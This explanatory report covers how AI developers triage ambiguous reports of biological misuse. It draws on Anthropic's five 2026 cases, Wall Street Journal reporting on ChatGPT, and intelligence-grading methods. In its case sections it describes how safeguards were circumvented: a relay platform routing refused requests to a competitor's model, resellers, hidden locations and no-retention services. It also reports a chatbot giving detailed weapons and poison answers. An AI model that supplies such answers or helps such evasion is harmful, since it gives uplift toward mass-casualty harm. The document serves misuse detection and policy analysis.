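# Triage of early, ambiguous reports of AI-enabled biological misuse

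## Where early reports come from and what triage means

Triage of AI-enabled biological misuse is the sorting of early reports that someone may be using an AI system to cause biological harm. Reviewers rank the reports by urgency and credibility, then decide which to close, watch, investigate or pass on. In emergency medicine, triage means sorting patients by how soon they need treatment. Reviewers of early misuse reports often also have to work out whether there is any misuse at all, because vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same questions, papers and laboratory orders.

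Until September 2026, the public had almost no real examples. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of scientists using the company's Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and did not assert that any intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

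### An invented report

Suppose a filter at an AI company blocks a request from a six-week-old account. The user wants help with a grant application on why some strains of an animal virus spread more easily than others. The user names a university laboratory and says the work will support a vaccine. Earlier conversations on the account were about statistics, figure layout and a cover letter. The payment card and network address are from different countries. The reviewer who opens the file has forty others waiting.

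The reviewer doesn't know who is typing. The account may belong to a doctoral student on a foreign exchange, or to several people. Anthropic found that a reseller was using one suspicious account to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so it may be a mistake to look for a single user.

The reviewer also does not know the purpose. The grant text states one, but a dishonest applicant would write much the same text as an honest one. The person typing may also be honest but mistaken about the purpose. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers on what was ultimately weapons work, and Anthropic points out that most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research.

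Laboratory access is just as uncertain, because a user can name a university without working there. It's also unclear whether the AI's help mattered. The filter blocked this request, but earlier answers may have advanced the project, or may have only repeated what is in any textbook.

### The vocabulary

The filter in the example is a *classifier*, an automated system that scores conversations and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. The grant proposal is *dual-use research*, meaning work whose results can be used both in medicine and to cause harm. Botulinum toxin is a standard example. Several countries pursued it as a weapon, and doctors now give it in tiny doses for migraine and muscle spasms.

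*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), defines it as performing complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. These gains can occur separately. A trained virologist who uses a chatbot to tidy up a data analysis gets the speed without the expertise, which is a much smaller worry for the reviewer of a report than a novice who acquires a skill.

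*Escalation* means passing a report to people with more authority or information, inside or outside the organisation. A *referral* is an escalation from a company to the police or another public authority. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is high or low, or how many reports its staff closed for each one they referred.

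A *single-source report* rests on one origin, however many people repeat it. For example, Engadget's coverage of Anthropic's five cases drew on the company's document and an interview with its head of threat intelligence, so it added no independent source. Repetition also tends to make a claim sound more certain. Anthropic had written of uses that *could* support weapons development, but Engadget described models "being used to develop biological weapons".

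A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is escalating a harmless case, as when the doctoral student loses an account and perhaps has to answer questions from the police. A *miss* is failing to escalate a harmful one. The best-known miss at an AI company involved a shooting rather than biology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting police to alarming chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

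### Who can see what

A report like the invented one would most likely come from an AI developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, separately describes developers' two main tools, classifiers and abuse monitoring. Classifiers score a model's inputs and outputs, but filtering on those scores can block a great deal of legitimate science and can miss a project whose pieces look harmless one at a time. Abuse monitoring follows a user's behaviour over time and may pick up a pattern when no single message looks alarming. Longer monitoring raises privacy concerns, however, and a persistent researcher may behave like a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) accordingly promise monitoring with privacy safeguards and review processes.

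A classifier also flags only what its designers built it to detect. Anthropic's biological filter did little to impede two of the five cases, both involving toxins. Anthropic explains that it built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these users were skilled researchers working on novel compounds. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that an account is harmless.

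Human investigators at the same company can also examine account records, payment details and links between accounts, but they have only that company's data. Under some commercial arrangements the developer keeps no record of the conversations, and a user may take the next question to a competitor. Software agents add a further difficulty because they carry out long tasks by running code and calling other programs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the relevant signs may be scattered across many of these steps, and that developers are not in a position to monitor the wider ecosystem of specialised biological software.

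Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the resulting problem "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost alone in seeing the early hazard and has the least institutional incentive to report it. Any harm happens elsewhere, and the people who see it never saw the conversation. This seems right for the invented case, where the reviewer can read the whole grant application but can't see what is in any of the freezers.

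Employees of a developer may know that a colleague closed a report too soon, which the logs would not show. Outside testers know where the safeguards are weak. Anthropic lists a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons production. A tester's findings can show that a user *could* get a dangerous answer, but not whether anyone has.

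Tips from users, friends or flatmates may contain evidence about intent that no developer has. A flatmate, for example, may have heard a threat or noticed equipment in the kitchen, but may also bear a grudge or mistake a home-brewing kit for something sinister.

Unlike chatbot makers, companies that sell synthetic DNA supply physical material. They compare orders with databases of hazardous sequences and check who the customer is, so a suspicious order comes with a name, an address and a payment. They don't know what the customer discussed with an AI system or bought elsewhere. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the databases are incomplete and some suppliers don't screen at all. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that screening was still voluntary in the United States in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make it compulsory.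 Their letter also asked Congress to require record-keeping for orders. Without such records, an investigator who receives the invented report may have no way to check whether the account holder ever bought anything.

Hospitals and clinical laboratories see actual illness, so their reports are the most reliable but usually the last to arrive. A cluster of patients shows that something has happened but not what caused it. One of the five cases involved a mosquito-borne virus that already circulates in nature, and Anthropic observes that a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Doctors are even less able to tell whether a chatbot played any part.

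Of the sources listed here, only police and intelligence services can question people, search premises and compel companies to hand over records. They usually need somebody else's report to have grounds for using these powers, but they sometimes detect a threat first. Gomez and colleagues examined one cluster of Russian influence operations that was discovered through intelligence analysis, investigative journalism and independent audits of the media. They judge that even pooled data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern. Biological misuse may differ from propaganda, but this case suggests that developers will not always be the first to know.

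Journalists can reach former employees and victims, and they can test public systems themselves. According to Mint, New York Times reporting found that publicly accessible models could give detailed information about biological weapons. Like a tester's finding, such a story shows what a model will produce on request, but it doesn't identify anyone who has used the answer.

The obvious remedy is to pool these partial views, and the Frontier Model Forum lists secure networks for sharing threat information among its proposals. It also says that the organisations have to trust each other, and that the law, users' privacy and commercial secrets limit what they can share.

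### Five steps from signal to action

The handling of a report can be divided into five steps, with a different person deciding at most of them. Job titles vary between organisations, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

1. Signal. A classifier blocks a request, a DNA company queries an order, or a flatmate writes to a support address. When the signal is automatic nobody decides anything in the moment. The people who set the filter's threshold made the decision in advance, for every user at once.
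2. Investigation. An analyst gathers the account's history, looks for linked accounts and checks whether the named laboratory exists. The head of the investigating team decides how far to dig and when to stop.
3. Credibility judgement. The analyst decides how far to believe the worrying explanation over the innocent ones. Where the science is unfamiliar, this needs a biologist as well.
4. Escalation decision. A manager with responsibility for safety and legal risk decides whether anyone else should hear of the case, and who. The analyst recommends, but ought not to be the only person who can say no.
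5. Action and feedback. The company decides what happens to the account. Only a public authority can decide what happens to the person. Both should then tell the analyst how the case turned out, so that the next judgement is better informed.

A block therefore starts the review process. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange tied to one worrying grant application, and the company still investigated because the virus research was to take place at a military institute. It then banned the accounts and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the process had to start again.

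Feedback is probably the weakest part of the process. If a developer refers the invented case to the police and they find an ordinary student, the reviewer may never find out. A reviewer who closes the file on a student who was a real threat may learn of the mistake only after the harm occurs.

### Intent, feasibility and the AI's contribution

Much confusion in these cases comes from failing to separate whether a person intends harm, whether they could cause it, and whether the AI system contributed. Any combination of answers is possible. An angry novice may intend harm but be unable to cause it. A virologist at a well-equipped institute has the means but most likely no wish to do harm. A capable and malicious person may have used a chatbot only to check spelling.

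Intent is the hardest of the three to establish early. Gomez and colleagues left it out of their escalation criteria because reviewers can rarely determine it during triage. They add that international health rules already require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. How much intent matters depends on what the organisation is about to do. Anthropic could close accounts for breaking its rules on where its service is available, without accusing the scientists of anything. Telling the police that a named person may be planning an attack is more serious and requires some reason to believe it. Anthropic takes plain statements of malice as a sign that the person is often not very sophisticated, which limits their value in triage.

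Feasibility depends on skill, materials, equipment and time. Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors remain constrained by their expertise and by the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and facilities, and insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A single fact can make both the feared outcome more feasible and the innocent explanation more likely. Confirmation that the university laboratory in the invented report is real would have both effects.

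The AI's contribution matters for repairing safeguards and for applying rules that cover only AI incidents, but it is a poor guide to danger. Using their criteria, Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged toxin plot that Indian authorities had disrupted, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded the case of a school shooter whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems had flagged, because someone could have detected the threat through the AI, but the AI had no part in causing it. This is defensible as a way to filter for AI incidents, but a reviewer who used the same criteria to decide whether to warn anybody would wrongly dismiss reports like these.

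Published evidence on what models can do is too mixed to settle these questions. Developers and researchers publish *evaluations*, controlled tests in which a model, or people working with one, attempt set tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, against 22.1 per cent for virologists answering within their own specialities. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. But in a randomized study of 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they made modest progress on intermediate steps. Some researchers think such laboratory studies understate the danger, because they regard hands-on know-how as less of a barrier than it seems.

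Even if all these figures are right, they don't help establish whether the account holder in the invented report means harm. For feasibility, they give at best an average over volunteers, and the account holder may have more training than the volunteers, or no laboratory. For contribution, a test score indicates how much help a model could have given, which can differ greatly from the help recorded in the conversation log. In a case of research on avian influenza, Anthropic examined the exchanges and estimated that its weaker models had supplied mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

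The one proper use of evaluations at this stage is to rule things out. If a model reliably fails at a task, it probably didn't get a novice through it. That inference used to be easier to make. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models. Reviewers who once closed files because the model wasn't good enough to matter now have to read them.

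## How AI developers investigate suspicious biological use

OpenAI and Anthropic have described in general terms how an automated flag can lead to a ban or a referral, and two disclosures from 2026 give some idea of what happens in practice.

### From flag to ban

Automated checks can run while a user waits for an answer, or later, on stored conversations. In a risk report, Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" as separate protections for models in one of its higher risk tiers. A real-time classifier has to be fast, and it can stop an answer before the user sees it. Offline monitoring runs too late to stop the answer, but it can examine weeks of messages together.

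OpenAI built a similar arrangement for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that also works on biological threats, describes the process. Automated monitoring flags conversations about biology, and OpenAI then analyses the results to see whether the model's responses are dangerous. Splitting the work this way keeps the volume manageable, since most conversations about biology involve homework, medical worries or ordinary research, and no company could pay people to read them all.

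When ChatGPT's monitoring detects a user planning to harm others, the conversation goes to human reviewers. According to Gizmodo, they can report the user to the police if they find an imminent threat to other people. The reviewers also have to allow for many innocent conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions people who ask about the news, express fear or anger, or discuss violence in fictional, historical or political ways. OpenAI clearly wrote that list with shootings and bombings in mind, so it is less useful for biology, where the worrying text may be a calm, competent grant application.

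If the reviewer is still worried, an investigator examines the company's other records on the user. These can reveal much more than the initial signal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts uncovered a website of copied academic work and an effort to hide the operators' Russian origins. Linked accounts may also show nothing suspicious. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group in Russia that was designing a swarm of armed drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

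Anthropic describes a weapons operation as "disrupted" when it has banned every account it could link to the people involved. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its policy. A ban ends the user's access but may not end the project. For example, a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that ran without it.

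The last decision is whom to tell. NTI describes contact with law enforcement as a step for extreme cases. Anthropic states that in each case in its September 2026 report it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Because of that qualification, when a case study doesn't mention the authorities, readers can't tell whether Anthropic decided not to inform them or informed them and left it out of the report.

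### Five cases from one company

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had yet published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were the most notable activity it had found between December 2025 and August 2026, so they do not represent typical use. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

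### Case 1: a grant application and a relay platform

The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread and to escape the immune system. Anthropic investigated despite the block because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

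All of this could be innocent. The virus can cause months of severe pain and has no licensed treatment, and similar research could help produce one. Armies also have ordinary reasons to study diseases that soldiers catch from mosquitoes.

Beyond the one grant, the investigation found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The request would normally have gone through this platform, which disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Its developers had also been using Claude through other accounts to build the platform. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the classifier's blocks, and they had added a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse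 them, so a scientist might still get an answer even if the classifier worked perfectly.

Anthropic banned the accounts, informed the affected AI laboratories and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. None of the other four case studies mentions informing authorities.

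The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results. Those documents emphasised functions that the virus had lost, which could be a disguise or an accurate description of the experiments. Anthropic inferred only that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It did not estimate how much Claude had contributed overall, and probably couldn't have, because it couldn't see much of the traffic.

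### Case 2: bird flu research on weaker models

Also in May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to help study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Related strains have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher's plan included genetic changes associated with airborne spread, and Anthropic classed it as research into a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Labels on the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

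The researcher had hidden their location and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, even a student editing a thesis, so the hidden location may have an innocent explanation. The researcher also worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the research could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

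The classifier blocks such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the thousands of messages exchanged over several weeks all went to models in the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. This is the only explicit estimate of uplift among the five cases, and it slightly understates the help. By the company's description, Claude also helped to plan studies and to interpret and prioritise experiments, which are normally a scientist's tasks. A better reason for reassurance is that the two models could not perform expert-level biology, so their advice may not have been very useful.

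Anthropic describes the research plan as very early-stage. It says it banned the users in all five cases, and it reports no other action against this researcher.

### Case 3: a proposal written in an hour

The third case also involved a grant application, for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The project concerned genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and its stated focus was weakening the virus. Many vaccines are based on weakened viruses, but Anthropic considers knowledge of which genes to remove to make a virus milder equally useful for keeping it harmful.

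The classifier allowed the work because of its stated focus on weakening. Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model than the ones in the bird flu case, drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the contingency plans. Anthropic does not estimate the uplift. A scientist might well spend weeks on such a document, so the model probably saved a lot of time, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the proposal was any good.

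The account looked more suspicious than the grant, but the warning signs were evidence about the reseller who ran it. Someone had created the account from a random email address shortly before use, its logins came through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Investigators could infer little from this about the scientist, who was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers and may not have known how the reseller operated.

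### Cases 4 and 5: venoms and toxins

In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of peptides (small proteins) from several kinds of venomous animal, and then to build software that generates improved versions. The stated aim was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that act on the targets involved in paralysis. Some of these molecules derive from toxins on a common control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

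Anthropic was also concerned because the work belonged to a state-supported research programme, and because international compliance assessments had raised worries about this class of toxins, and about AI-assisted weapons work on them, in the same location. It took the researchers' citations of articles on the dual-use nature of protein design as a sign that they understood the danger. That is weak evidence, since a conscientious scientist would cite the same articles.

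In the fifth case, a researcher used a computer to redesign toxins under a national research programme, again largely for stated medical purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of epidemic priorities. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe these materials vaguely. Someone concealing a weapons project might do that, but so might a scientist protecting unpublished results from competitors or following an employer's confidentiality rules.

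Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the work in both cases, as its designers intended, and Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift for either. It banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional access rules. Those rules also prohibit harmless use of Claude from the users' country, so the bans don't show whether the work was related to weapons.

The choice of rule limits what can be learned from the five cases about Anthropic's judgement. If a researcher in a supported country had built the same venom atlas under their own name, Anthropic would have had to judge the work on its biology alone, and none of the cases shows what it would have done.

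### A sweep of 30 days, and the conversations nobody kept

Anthropic also swept 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science, even though the group was already under suspicion. A link to such an institution therefore can't justify much alarm on its own. Because the sweep was limited to this group, it doesn't show how common misuse is among Claude's users in general. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it searched or how many of the efforts had notable dual-use potential.

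The sweep could include only what Anthropic could see. Under an arrangement called *zero data retention*, the developer does not keep a customer's messages or the model's answers. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want this, but it leaves investigators without most of the evidence. A real-time classifier may still be able to block a message as it passes, but investigators cannot later read the user's earlier messages or work out how much help the model gave. They also cannot search old conversations once they have learned what to look for.

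In the first case, Anthropic could observe the relay platform's developers because they had built the platform partly through accounts outside the no-retention service. The scientists who used the platform reached Claude through that service, and they continued to do so through partner companies after the bans. Anthropic therefore learned a good deal about how the platform worked, but presumably much less about what most of its customers were researching.

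### The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI

Journalists, not OpenAI, made the company's cases public. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into ChatGPT users who had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises the main claims: hundreds of users worldwide had made such requests, the chatbot had given detailed answers, and OpenAI had banned the accounts without notifying law enforcement, which US law did not require it to do.

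Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) describes the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The central facts, the bans and the lack of any report to police, come from unnamed sources, whom International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* calls "people familiar with the matter".

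The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also recounts the Journal's reporting on GPT-5, the model that gave the answers. OpenAI internally flagged the model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the risk rating that autumn.

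OpenAI's own statements cover much less, and don't confirm the number of users, the bans or the absence of referrals. It apparently told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, which suggests that it recognised the conversations the Journal was asking about. It also said that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it alerts the police when a risk of harm is imminent and credible, International Business Times UK reports. A spokesperson added that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

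The difference between poisons and infectious agents also matters for triage. A poison usually threatens one person or household, while an infectious agent could threaten a great many people, but a poisoner needs much less skill and could act sooner. A person who asks about poisons may also be a crime writer, or the owner of a dog that has eaten something in the garden. A reviewer would want to know how many of the "hundreds" belonged in each group, and "most" is too vague to show that.

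The retellings differ on other points. Pearl dates the queries to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they began arriving that summer, which could mean they continued for a full year. According to The Decoder, employees judged that a high school biology student could follow some of the answers, but Herald Business attributes that judgement to outside experts on biology and terrorism. Pearl also notes that the Journal did not fully explain how the queries were discovered but strongly implied that they came from real users, not testers. The Journal found similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but CybersecAsia notes that it is still unclear whether those were malicious or tests of the systems.

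If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI's stated requirement of imminent risk may explain why hundreds of bans led to no referrals. That requirement suits a shooting, where a user may name a school and a date. Biological work is slow, so someone could spend months acquiring knowledge and materials before posing an imminent threat, and by then they might have stopped asking a chatbot about it.

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases would probably not have met this test either. Anthropic says it does not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats, yet it told government authorities about the relay platform, so it must have applied some other standard for that disclosure. The comparison is limited, because sharing intelligence about a foreign platform is a lesser step than giving police a customer's name.

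OpenAI has since reported far more referrals, though for harms of every kind. In a post of 30 October, it reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that this is the company's own claim and that the post gives no breakdown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned biology. An earlier Journal report put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. If both figures are right and count the same thing, the rate rose more than 25-fold. The Tumbler Ridge shooting may account for part of the increase.

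OpenAI may give more detail in a Community Safety Report that it will publish in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples (TecnoAndroid, *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*). Many of the conversations in the Journal's story will probably fall outside that period, since they go back to the summer of 2025.

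### What outsiders can check

Companies can publish precise information about misuse, whether by choice or because they have to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. For the Russian influence campaign, OpenAI named the organisation that the accounts were promoting, so a sceptical reader can look for the copied articles.

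Elsewhere in its September report, Anthropic prints specifics such as the web domains, network addresses and app names of a dating scam. In the biological cases it withholds the institutions, the countries, the techniques and most details of the agents. It does this with good reason, because the scientists may have done nothing wrong and naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. A fuller account of dangerous research might also help someone copy it. But readers therefore have to take the facts on trust. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

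The evidence of what the models wrote is somewhat better for OpenAI. Scientists and defence experts apparently read the ChatGPT conversations and found some of the answers accurate, whereas the five case studies rely on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The AI laboratories and authorities that Anthropic informed about the relay platform could confirm parts of that case, but Anthropic does not name them.

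Anthropic has disclosed far more than OpenAI about how it reached its decisions. It gives its reasons for suspicion in enough detail for a reader to disagree with some of them. OpenAI has described only a general test and reported an outcome. An outsider can't tell whether its staff looked into a particular user's identity and other conversations before deciding against a referral, or banned the account without doing so.

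None of this shows that one company handles reports better than the other, because their cases were different and each might have acted quite differently on the other's. The users in OpenAI's cases were mostly asking about poisons, and the public knows almost nothing about who they were. Anthropic's five cases involved working scientists, several with state support.

### The argument for trusted access

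Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier can't be the only safeguard. A classifier scores text, so someone designing a painkiller and someone designing a paralysing agent get the same score if they ask for the same calculation. Depending on how strict the classifier's setting is, the company either blocks both or helps both.

In the other cases, Anthropic's investigators had account records, payment and network data, and, in one of them, thousands of messages, but the company still could not determine whether the research was legitimate. It erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A filter that briefly checks a single message is unlikely to judge legitimacy any better.

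Anthropic favours *trusted access*, under which a company gives sensitive biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Classifiers would still restrict access to the most dangerous content, and the company would keep enough data to detect misuse. Anthropic calls this the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It already restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on Claude Fable 5, which gives legitimate scientists a reason to apply. OpenAI has similar programmes, in which approved researchers face fewer automated restrictions, according to International Business Times UK.

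If the student in the previous section's invented report had registered their work, the company would have had their name, university and project on file before their first question. The reviewer could have called the laboratory or compared the blocked request with the registered work. A mismatch would still have had several possible explanations, but the reviewer would have known whom to ask.

The five cases do not support the proposal well, however, because most of these users seem to have been genuine scientists at real institutions, and a credential check would have confirmed that. A state weapons programme can supply genuine credentials for its staff, and the Soviet example shows that the staff may sincerely believe their work is defensive. A company can instead refuse whole countries or institutions, but Anthropic's regional rules already did that, and people got round them in all five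 cases.

Identity checks would at least make reselling harder. A reseller who now opens accounts with random email addresses would need real scientists to lend their names, and requests from a dozen unrelated customers on one account would soon fall outside its registered project. Some users would go elsewhere, and the relay platform's developers had already arranged to redirect requests that Claude refused. Trusted access at one company therefore achieves little unless its competitors adopt it too, and Anthropic says it is encouraged that some have taken similar steps.

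Investigations also burden honest researchers. A scientist at a small institute in a poor country may find it much harder to prove who she is than a professor at a famous university, who can do so in minutes. That scientist may also be working on diseases that richer countries neglect.

The scheme would probably work best against the kind of user in the Journal's story, because few people who ask a chatbot for poison recipes could show they have a laboratory and a supervisor. It would work least well against a government with its own laboratory and supervisors.

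## Judging a single source and ruling out innocent explanations

Most early reports come from a single source, such as a conversation log, a tip or an odd order. Before assessing the danger, a reviewer has to decide how much of the report to believe and which innocent explanations the evidence rules out. Intelligence officers, police and epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, and some of their worst mistakes concerned biological weapons.

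### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty code* during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it to grade raw intelligence. An analyst gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) sets out the grades as the US Army used them.

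| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number depends on how well the content fits everything else the analyst knows. Analysts are supposed to judge the two separately. A trusted informant may pass on a wild rumour (A5), and a known liar may say something that other people confirm (E1). An F means only that the analyst has no record to go on, not that the source is worse than an E. Most people who come to the attention of an AI company's reviewers would get an F.

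In practice, analysts struggle to keep the two grades separate. Samet describes an army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports carried any rating. Of the ratings officers gave, 87 per cent paired a letter with its matching number, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources mostly report true things. But if most ratings are B2, they don't help readers much.

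Samet then tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course, and repeated the test two weeks later. Only about a quarter of them treated the scales as independent. When he asked how likely a report from a "fairly reliable" source was to be true, their answers ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. For a "not usually reliable" source, they ranged from 15 to 70 per cent. Each captain was fairly consistent between sessions, and they mostly agreed on which combinations were better. But someone reading a grade might attach a very different probability to it than the person who assigned it. Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single number for the chance that the report is true.

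Recent work hasn't fully settled how well people use the code. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without that background to rate information with various grades. The two groups judged in much the same way, although only 62 per cent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales. Earlier research had found that analysts gave less consistent answers when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues showed that this result may have come from how the earlier researchers scored inconsistency. With a different scoring rule, partly conflicting grades produced the most consistent answers.

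The code still seems worth using for triage, mainly because it makes the reviewer consider who is speaking before judging whether the story sounds right. A short written reason beside each grade would deal with much of the problem Samet found.

### Grading one flagged conversation

The invented report from the first section, about the grant application and the animal virus, can't have one grade because it contains several claims.

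The least doubtful claim is that the account sent this text on this date. It comes from the company's own log, and billing and network records also show that the account was active, so a rating of A1 is fair.

The claim that the user works at the named university and wants to help develop a vaccine is much shakier. It comes from a stranger, so the letter is F. The content is plausible and fits the earlier conversations about statistics and a cover letter, but those come from the same stranger. The reviewer might rate the claim F3.

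The claim that prompted the review is that someone may be preparing to cause harm. This is an inference from a classifier's flag, not something a person has said, so the letter should reflect how often such flags have turned out to matter. If most earlier flags came from harmless accounts, the classifier gets a D. That doesn't make it a bad classifier, since its designers may have set it to catch almost everything. The number is 6 until somebody has looked for evidence.

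A careless summary can make the last claim seem to share the first claim's A1 rating. For example, "Logs confirm that the user sought help with how a virus spreads" is accurate, but a manager who skims it may remember it as a confirmed attempt at misuse.

The reviewer can also use the grades to decide what to do next. An F3 can become an F1 if the university confirms by telephone that the student and the project exist, provided that the reviewer finds the number without relying on anything the user supplied. But an anxious question from an AI company's security team could damage an innocent student's reputation with her supervisor, so the reviewer might ask only whether the project exists, without saying why.

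A D6 needs a different kind of check. The reviewer has to look for evidence that would be more likely to come from a dangerous user than from a student. Interest in how a virus spreads doesn't qualify, because a vaccine researcher would have it too.

### How one informant came to look like several

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that this change rested largely on information from one man.

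Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum abroad. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but refused to let the Americans question him. It sent its notes to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

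The DIA branch did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. It thought its job was to pass his reports on, and that vetting was up to the analysts who read them. The analysts found his story consistent and technically plausible, but they could not check from their desks whether he had been where he claimed.

The wording meanwhile grew firmer. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claim to a single source and said the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 a report that also drew on Curveball judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, used the words "we know" when he spoke to senators.

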